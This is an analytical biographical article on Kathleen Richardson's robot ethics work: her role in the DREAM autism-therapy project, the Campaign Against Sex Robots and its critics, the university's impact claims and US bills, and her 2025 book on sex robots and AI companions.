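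Her use of the theory to interpret autism itself is more speculative. Some autistic children say "you sat down" when they mean "I sat down". Researchers often treat this as a language error, but Richardson suggests that such a child may experience himself as part of the listener. He may also be repeating the phrase as an adult said it to him, and the words alone don't show which explanation is right.

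### A temporary aid

A DREAM researcher could accept Richardson's whole argument about attachment and still continue the work, because nobody in the project proposed Nao as a parent. The child met the robot for a limited number of sessions, with an adult present and a therapist in control, to practise skills for use with people. In a survey by the project, 85% of 416 respondents found the use of such robots acceptable. More than a third of the respondents were parents, therapists or teachers of autistic children.

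The attachment argument does not apply to that case, and Richardson more or less concedes this in her writing. When parents asked how early exposure to a robot might affect learning, she and her colleagues replied that the short sessions were not a problem "for now", though longer exposure would need study. The last chapter of her book also has a section called "Robots as Useful Tools Without Pathologising Autism".

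Her concern about stigma applies. Roderick, building on her work, argues that a robot between therapist and child is never neutral, because it changes the interaction it is supposed to assist. This is plausible, but it is an argument about meaning. Showing that the therapy lowers anyone's view of the children would take evidence from the children and the people around them.

A more practical worry is that robots introduced as an aid may end up replacing people. In both conditions of DREAM's experiments, a human mediator sat with the child, so the robot replaced the other adult, the one the child interacted with. Skövde gives the cost of therapy as a reason for the project on its page, and David and his colleagues present reduced human workload as a benefit of robots. That could mean more therapy for children who now get very little, but it could also mean less time with people. Some parents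 feared this and told the ethics team that robots might appeal because they saved labour, though the team thought robot therapy was probably the more expensive option at that stage. Richardson's argument becomes relevant again if health services use robots to reduce the time people spend with children.

### Criticism from inside the project

Richardson worked on the ethics of a technology whose basic rationale she rejected, and the grant that paid for its development also funded her work. She wrote in 2017 that she tried "as much as possible" to bring autism advocacy and critical perspectives into her evaluations. Her position gave her access that an outside critic would have struggled to get to the experiments, the parents and the engineers. It also helped her get five colleagues from the technical side to sign a paper that disputed their project's premise.

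It may also have limited what she could conclude. *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Autistic Children* (2020), a reply to the 2018 paper, criticises Richardson and her co-authors for keeping to DREAM's limited brief and reaching few conclusions about whether robots should be involved at all. The reply is much harsher about using robots to condition children's behaviour, and favours robots that children direct themselves.

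The criticism is fair to the joint paper but less fair to Richardson, who wrote in *Challenging Sociality*, published the same year, "There is no machine in the human being." Yet in 2019 she and 26 colleagues signed the project's summary of its results, which called robot-enhanced therapy promising. Large research projects often list everyone as an author, so her signature doesn't prove that she agreed with every line. But it makes her published position on the therapy less clear than her position on sex robots, which she was campaigning against at the same time.

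## Why did she campaign against sex robots, and what came of it?

Richardson launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in September 2015 with Erik Billing, who studied robot learning at the University of Skövde. They were colleagues on the DREAM project, which had been running for about a year and a half. A Goldsmiths news item from the time, *Campaign to ban sex robot research is "shortsighted"*, credits both with starting and leading the campaign. The BBC had reported on the campaign by 15 September, when Siegel's *Call for a ban on robots designed as sex toys* (2015) shared the story with roboticists.

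Richardson explained the reasoning in a four-page paper the same month. Nordic Model Now!'s 2017 interview with her, *What the idea of "sex robots" tells us about prostitution*, traces her opposition back to hearing advocates claim that sex robots would soon replace prostitutes.

### The argument from prostitution

David Levy's *Love and Sex with Robots* explicitly compares buying a sex robot to paying a prostitute. In *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, Richardson objects to sex robots because of this similarity. She argues that in a paid encounter only the buyer counts as a subject, someone whose thoughts and feelings matter. The buyer ignores what the seller feels, or imagines that she feels whatever suits him. A robot has no feelings to ignore, so it fits the seller's role exactly, and Richardson thinks this is why prostitution seemed such a natural model to Levy. In her view, building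 the robots would reinforce the same disregard among people.

Richardson told Broadly, a Vice website, that she is concerned about how the technology "reinforces and contributes to society's inequalities". She doesn't think anyone can wrong the robot itself.

Her evidence about buyers comes mainly from a 2009 study in which Melissa Farley, Julie Bindel and a colleague interviewed men who pay for sex. One man compared it to renting a girlfriend from a catalogue. Another said, "I feel sorry for these girls but this is what I want". The second remark doesn't quite support Richardson's argument, because the man has noticed how the women feel and goes ahead anyway. That may be worse than not noticing, but it is a different fault, and it's hard to see how he could practise it on a machine without feelings.

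To explain the missing empathy, she draws on Simon Baron-Cohen, who thinks men have less empathy than women and connects the difference with crime and sexual abuse. In 2015 she accepted his claim about the sexes with little scrutiny. Three years later she attacked his account of autism, though she could consistently reject that account and still accept what he says about men who buy sex.

Levy also suggests that robots could reduce prostitution. Richardson replies that dolls and vibrators have been on sale for years without having that effect. The share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. But nobody knows how many would have paid without these substitutes. Vibrators, as she says herself, also sell mainly to women, while most buyers of sex are men. Her figures are a fair reply to a confident prediction that robots will shrink the trade, but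 they don't show that robots will enlarge it.

### Slaves were never tools

Richardson rejected arguments for robot rights in a second paper, *Sex Robot Matters*, which came out in print in 2016 and online in June 2017. Philosophers had begun to make these arguments, and some thought that protecting humanlike robots would promote empathy between people. Treating some robots as persons might be one response to the objection that prostitution treats a person as a thing.

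She starts from a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* that writers on robotics like to quote. Aristotle describes the slave as a living tool and adds that masters would not need slaves if looms could weave by themselves. Richardson replies that slaves were never tools. Unlike tools, they resisted, Spartacus most famously, and their masters had to hold them by force. Aristotle was describing a slave as the owner saw him. She argues that anyone who compares robots with slaves adopts the owner's view, in which people can be owned and possessions can start to look like people.

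Richardson agrees with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that robots are mere appliances, but objects to Bryson's use of the language of slavery to make the point. The philosopher David Gunkel argues that the question of machine rights requires us to rethink moral consideration "all the way down". Richardson fears this would lower the standing of human beings, because a society that accepts machines as persons will more easily treat people as objects.

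This argument is convincing against Bryson's vocabulary but weaker against Gunkel, because even if every human being is a subject, other things could be subjects too. Richardson's test would also be harder to defend if somebody built a machine that resisted its owner. Her rejection of robot personhood depends less on Aristotle than on her older conviction that persons and things differ in what they are.

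### A ban or a discussion?

Kate Devlin, a computer scientist then at Goldsmiths, University of London, replied on 17 September 2015 with *In defence of sex machines*. She agreed that somebody should challenge Levy's picture and that a discussion of gender and sex in robotics was long overdue, but she thought a ban was shortsighted. She argued that men had designed sex robots for men, as they had designed smartphones that suit a man's hand, and that designers should try something else. A robot, in her view, didn't have to be female or fit either sex. She also suggested using sex robots in therapy for offenders, but the closest precedent she offered was a proposal to use virtual reality.

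It was never quite clear whether Richardson wanted a ban. De Montfort's press office announced that she was calling for one, but Broadly reported that she and Billing did not want to ban sex dolls entirely. In her paper, she proposed the campaign to get people in robotics to discuss prostitution more widely. But she modelled it on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which does want a ban.

In *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg first complain that the campaign's goal is unclear. They write that it is easy to argue for asking manufacturers to think about stereotypes but much harder to argue for prohibiting a product that people use in private, so nobody can judge the campaign without knowing which of these is its goal. They suspect that the ambiguity helped with publicity, since a call for a ban attracts reporters and the campaigners can retreat to a milder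 demand when challenged, but they admit that this is speculation.

The comparison with killer robots also had a weakness. In a conference abstract, *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?*, Richardson quotes an Oxford academic who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons but would not sign one against sex robots. There is good reason to distinguish the two, because a weapon kills people regardless of anyone's attitudes. The harm Richardson expects from a sex robot depends on it affecting how its owner thinks about and treats women, which requires a different kind of evidence to show.

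Danaher and his co-authors also doubt that anyone else has to follow Levy's model. The makers of Roxxxy, an early sex robot, advertised a personality called "Frigid Farah" that showed reluctance when the user made advances. Danaher and his co-authors suggest that regulators could forbid that setting and require every robot to signal consent. I think Richardson has the stronger argument here, because a robot programmed to say yes hasn't consented, and a man who gets used to a guaranteed yes hasn't learned much about asking for consent.

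### The dispute over sex work

Defenders of sex workers' rights object to her account of prostitution itself. Danaher and colleagues draw on the sociologist Teela Sanders and her colleagues to point out that a minority of clients commit violence and that regular clients and sex workers often respect one another. They add that people also ignore the feelings of massage therapists and carpenters, yet nobody concludes that society should abolish those trades. Richardson would reply that sex is different because no payment can compensate a person for giving her body over to another.

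Eleanor Hancock, who once worked with the campaign, is a more telling critic. In *Should society accept sex robots?*, Hancock (2020) explains that she first studied women who sold sex outdoors, whose clients did seem to lack empathy. She then studied women who worked indoors through agencies and found their experiences overwhelmingly different. She argues that many sex workers earn their living as much by conversation and emotional support as by sex, and that some webcam performers never meet a client. She therefore doubts that robots could replace sex workers.

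Hancock accuses Richardson of likening sex workers to robots. That is unfair to the 2015 paper, in which Richardson attributes the parallel to Levy and attacks it. But she does generalise from some buyers to all of them, and Hancock's change of mind shows how much a researcher's view of buyers depends on whom the researcher happens to meet. Even Levy's text is ambiguous about whether buyers care what sex workers feel. He expects robots to be more appealing than prostitutes because their displays of affection will be more convincing. A client who cares whether the affection is convincing wants a person to want him, or at least wants to believe it, so he isn't simply indifferent to her feelings.

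### What dolls do to the men who own them

There is little direct evidence that sex dolls or robots change how men treat women. In 2020 Hancock knew of none linking them to violence. She cites Devlin's book *Turned On*, in which doll owners show no aggression towards their dolls and often care more about the emotional side of the relationship than the physical one. This is somewhat reassuring, but men who talk to researchers about their dolls are unlikely to be typical, and tenderness towards a doll is a poor guide to how a man would treat a girlfriend. Richardson calls such attachment a "narcissistic relationship", according to De Montfort University.

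The nearest comparison is pornography. Danaher and his co-authors cite some studies that associate it with more sexual violence, some that associate it with less, and others that are inconclusive. Sex robots might likewise embolden users to commit sexual violence, or make it less likely by satisfying them. Because of this uncertainty, Danaher and his co-authors recommend research and close observation before any ban, which seems right for robots that look like adults.

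Some researchers have proposed child sex dolls as a treatment that would keep paedophiles from abusing children. *Property, Personhood, and the End of Love* (Caon, 2026) cites a 2019 paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology that found no demonstrated therapeutic benefit and warned that the dolls might desensitise users and narrow the gap between fantasy and abuse. The evidence doesn't establish that the dolls have these effects, but since nobody has shown a benefit, a legislator has little to weigh against even an uncertain risk to children.

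### The change of name

The campaign's next phase began on 4 July 2020, during the first Covid lockdowns, when Richardson held an online workshop called "Sex Tech, Robots & AI: A Feminist Response". It had speakers from ten feminist organisations and, by De Montfort's count, more than 200 participants. A reading group grew out of the workshop and met online on Saturdays. The group became the Feminist Academy of Technology and Ethics (FATES), which also took up deepfakes, virtual pornography and surrogacy.

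The group's book was Richardson and Odlind's *Man-Made Women* (2022). Charlotta Odlind, a women's rights campaigner in Brussels, was by then the campaign's manager, and FiLiA's *#133 Who's Afraid of Sex Robots?*, a podcast from March 2021, presents her and Richardson as its leaders. (The book's acknowledgements date the online event to 2021, but its first chapter and De Montfort both give 2020.)

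The book is an openly partisan, radical feminist reply to academics who, in the editors' view, had mostly defended the dolls. The contributors include Sheila Jeffreys, a veteran campaigner against prostitution and pornography, and Caitlin Roper of the Australian group Collective Shout. The editors argue that the same mechanisms of abuse lie behind adult and child dolls, although they acknowledge that the public usually opposes only child dolls. This is their most contestable claim, because children, unlike women, can't consent to sex, so a child doll depicts something that is always a crime.

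In 2021 the organisation became the Campaign Against Porn Robots. Richardson and Odlind hold that sex is something human beings do together, so nobody can have it with an object, and that manufacturers are selling three-dimensional pornography. The new name doesn't seem to have lasted. The campaign's pages *who are we* and *our story* use the original name, though neither is dated and the first still describes her book on sex robots as nearly finished. TU Wien's page for her 2026 lecture is better evidence, and it also refers to the Campaign Against Sex Robots.

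### The influence De Montfort claimed

In its submission to the 2021 research assessment, De Montfort argued that Richardson's work had changed public debate and informed the regulation of sex robots "in the UK and USA". Some parts of the university's case are better supported than others.

The claim about campaigning groups is the strongest. The head of FiLiA, a British women's rights charity, testified that sex robots had become part of its remit because of Richardson, and NotBuyingIt, which campaigns against the sex industry, gave a similar statement. Many such groups also signed *An Open Letter on the Dangers of Normalising Sex Dolls & Sex Robots* alongside the campaign. They already opposed the sex industry, so she added a subject to their work without having to change their views.

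De Montfort also credits her arguments with helping Elijah Rising, a group in Houston, to "close down" a sex doll brothel through a petition with over 13,000 supporters. But Hancock describes Christian groups opposing the brothels' arrival in the city, and the petition's web address refers to keeping them out, so the campaigners probably stopped a brothel from opening rather than closing an existing one.

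On regulation, the summary mentions Britain, but the supporting detail covers only two American bills. The first was the Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots (CREEPER) Act of 2017. De Montfort reports that its sponsor, Representative Dan Donovan, contacted Richardson for written evidence, and describes the bill's aim as halting the development of paedophilic robots. But according to the Congressional Record's *Curbing Realistic Exploitative Electronic Pedophilic Robots Act of 2017* (2018), the bill would only have prohibited importing or transporting child sex dolls, and did not cover adult dolls, which are most of what the campaign opposes.

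ProPublica's *H.R.4655* shows that the House passed the bill by voice vote on 13 June 2018 and that the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee the next day. LegiScan's *US HB4655* shows that it died there. De Montfort's statement that the Senate did not approve the bill is accurate, though the Senate never voted on it. Representative Vern Buchanan introduced a second version in September 2020. These records don't show what Richardson contributed to the bill, and the university is the only source for that.

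The bill also made a much stronger claim than the Australian research warning. Alex F. Levy, in *The "CREEPER Act" Would Be Yet Another Unconstitutional Law from Congress*, quotes the bill's finding that such dolls "cause the rape of minors". Ten years after the campaign began, Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga were still asking in *Sex Robots and the AI Act* (2025) whether existing rules in Europe were adequate.

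### *Sex Robots: The End of Love*

Richardson's 2025 book bases the campaign's argument on a broader idea, which she calls property relations. She uses the term for any economic, political, ethical or cultural system "where people and things are interchangeable", as she puts it on her website. Slavery is the clearest example. She argues that pornography, prostitution and child sexual abuse are also examples, and that sex robots come out of all three.

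Richardson sorts ways of relating to others by pronoun. The "egocentric I" is the outlook of an owner, for whom other people exist to be used; Aristotle's master would be an example. The "undifferentiated we" is the outlook of progressive thinkers who reject that hierarchy and stress that everything is connected. Richardson thinks that by playing down the differences between the sexes, or between people and machines, they make it easier to accept a machine as a girlfriend. She regards the phrase "sex work" as a product of the same thinking. Her alternative is the I-you attachment that she had developed from Buber and attachment theory in her autism research.

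The book therefore depends less on Levy than the 2015 paper did. If love requires two people who can each be changed by the other, no redesign will make a robot capable of it, and Danaher's proposal for better sex robots doesn't answer the objection. But the subtitle is also a prediction, and a definition of love can't show that it will come true. A man might own a doll, agree that it doesn't love him, and still have friends and a marriage. Sex robots would end love only if they displaced relationships between people, and whether they would is again a question about behaviour.

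Caon, a researcher in Milan and Rotterdam, finds the book persuasive on sex robots but too sweeping on the industries behind them. She cites one study in which queer feminist pornography gave women much more sexual agency than mainstream pornography did, and a review which found that LGBTQ+ adolescents often use pornography to learn things that schools don't teach. On prostitution, she contrasts Richardson's position with that of Amnesty International, which argues that criminalising buyers or sellers exposes sex workers to more violence. That objection applies to the Nordic model, the policy Richardson favoured in 2016, which punishes buyers and helps sellers to leave. Caon also suspects that the three pronouns reflect Western ideas of property and personhood. She advises readers to treat the book as a normative political argument, not as sociology, which seems the fairest way to read it.

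Julie Bindel's review in *The Spectator* is much warmer. Bindel describes Richardson as probably the country's most eminent expert on AI replicas of humans, and singles out the chapter on I-you attachment. She is hardly neutral, since she co-wrote the 2009 study of buyers on which Richardson's first paper relied. The reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, also praised Richardson's warning, but blamed human depravity and the sexual revolution where Richardson blames patriarchy. Danaher and his co-authors had predicted that only a highly conservative sexual ethic could support a general campaign against sex robots. Richardson's ethic isn't conservative in that sense, because it requires mutuality but not marriage, though conservatives can use much of what she says.

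### On television, and on AI companions

Richardson discussed AI on air before the campaign made her well known. In 2014 she appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* with the philosopher Nick Bostrom to discuss whether AI threatened humanity. Her first book is an anthropological study of where the fear of annihilation comes from, rather than an estimate of the danger. After 2015 she was mostly invited to talk about sex robots, and De Montfort lists BBC News, Fox News, Channel 4 News and Netflix among the outlets that featured her.

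Levy remained her regular opponent, from their joint podcast in 2009 to the Toronto debate in 2016. The programme for the August 2026 Love and Sex with Robots congress, which he founded, lists him as giving opening remarks.

*Rebranding sex robots*, a study of 86 publicity interviews and press releases from the manufacturer Realbotix, describes the company's move from sex robots to general humanoids, which it now promotes for their social intelligence. Richardson's recent statements cover this wider market. In the 2025 book she groups companion robots and "AI girlfriends" with sex dolls, and calls them all a Trojan horse that will do people irrevocable harm. She replies to the claim that they relieve loneliness by arguing that they tend to deepen people's withdrawal from one another and so add to its causes.

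On her website she goes further and warns that humanity may destroy itself, along with animals and the environment. She attributes this danger to the violence in people's relationships and their wish to turn everything into property, and does not mention machines escaping human control.
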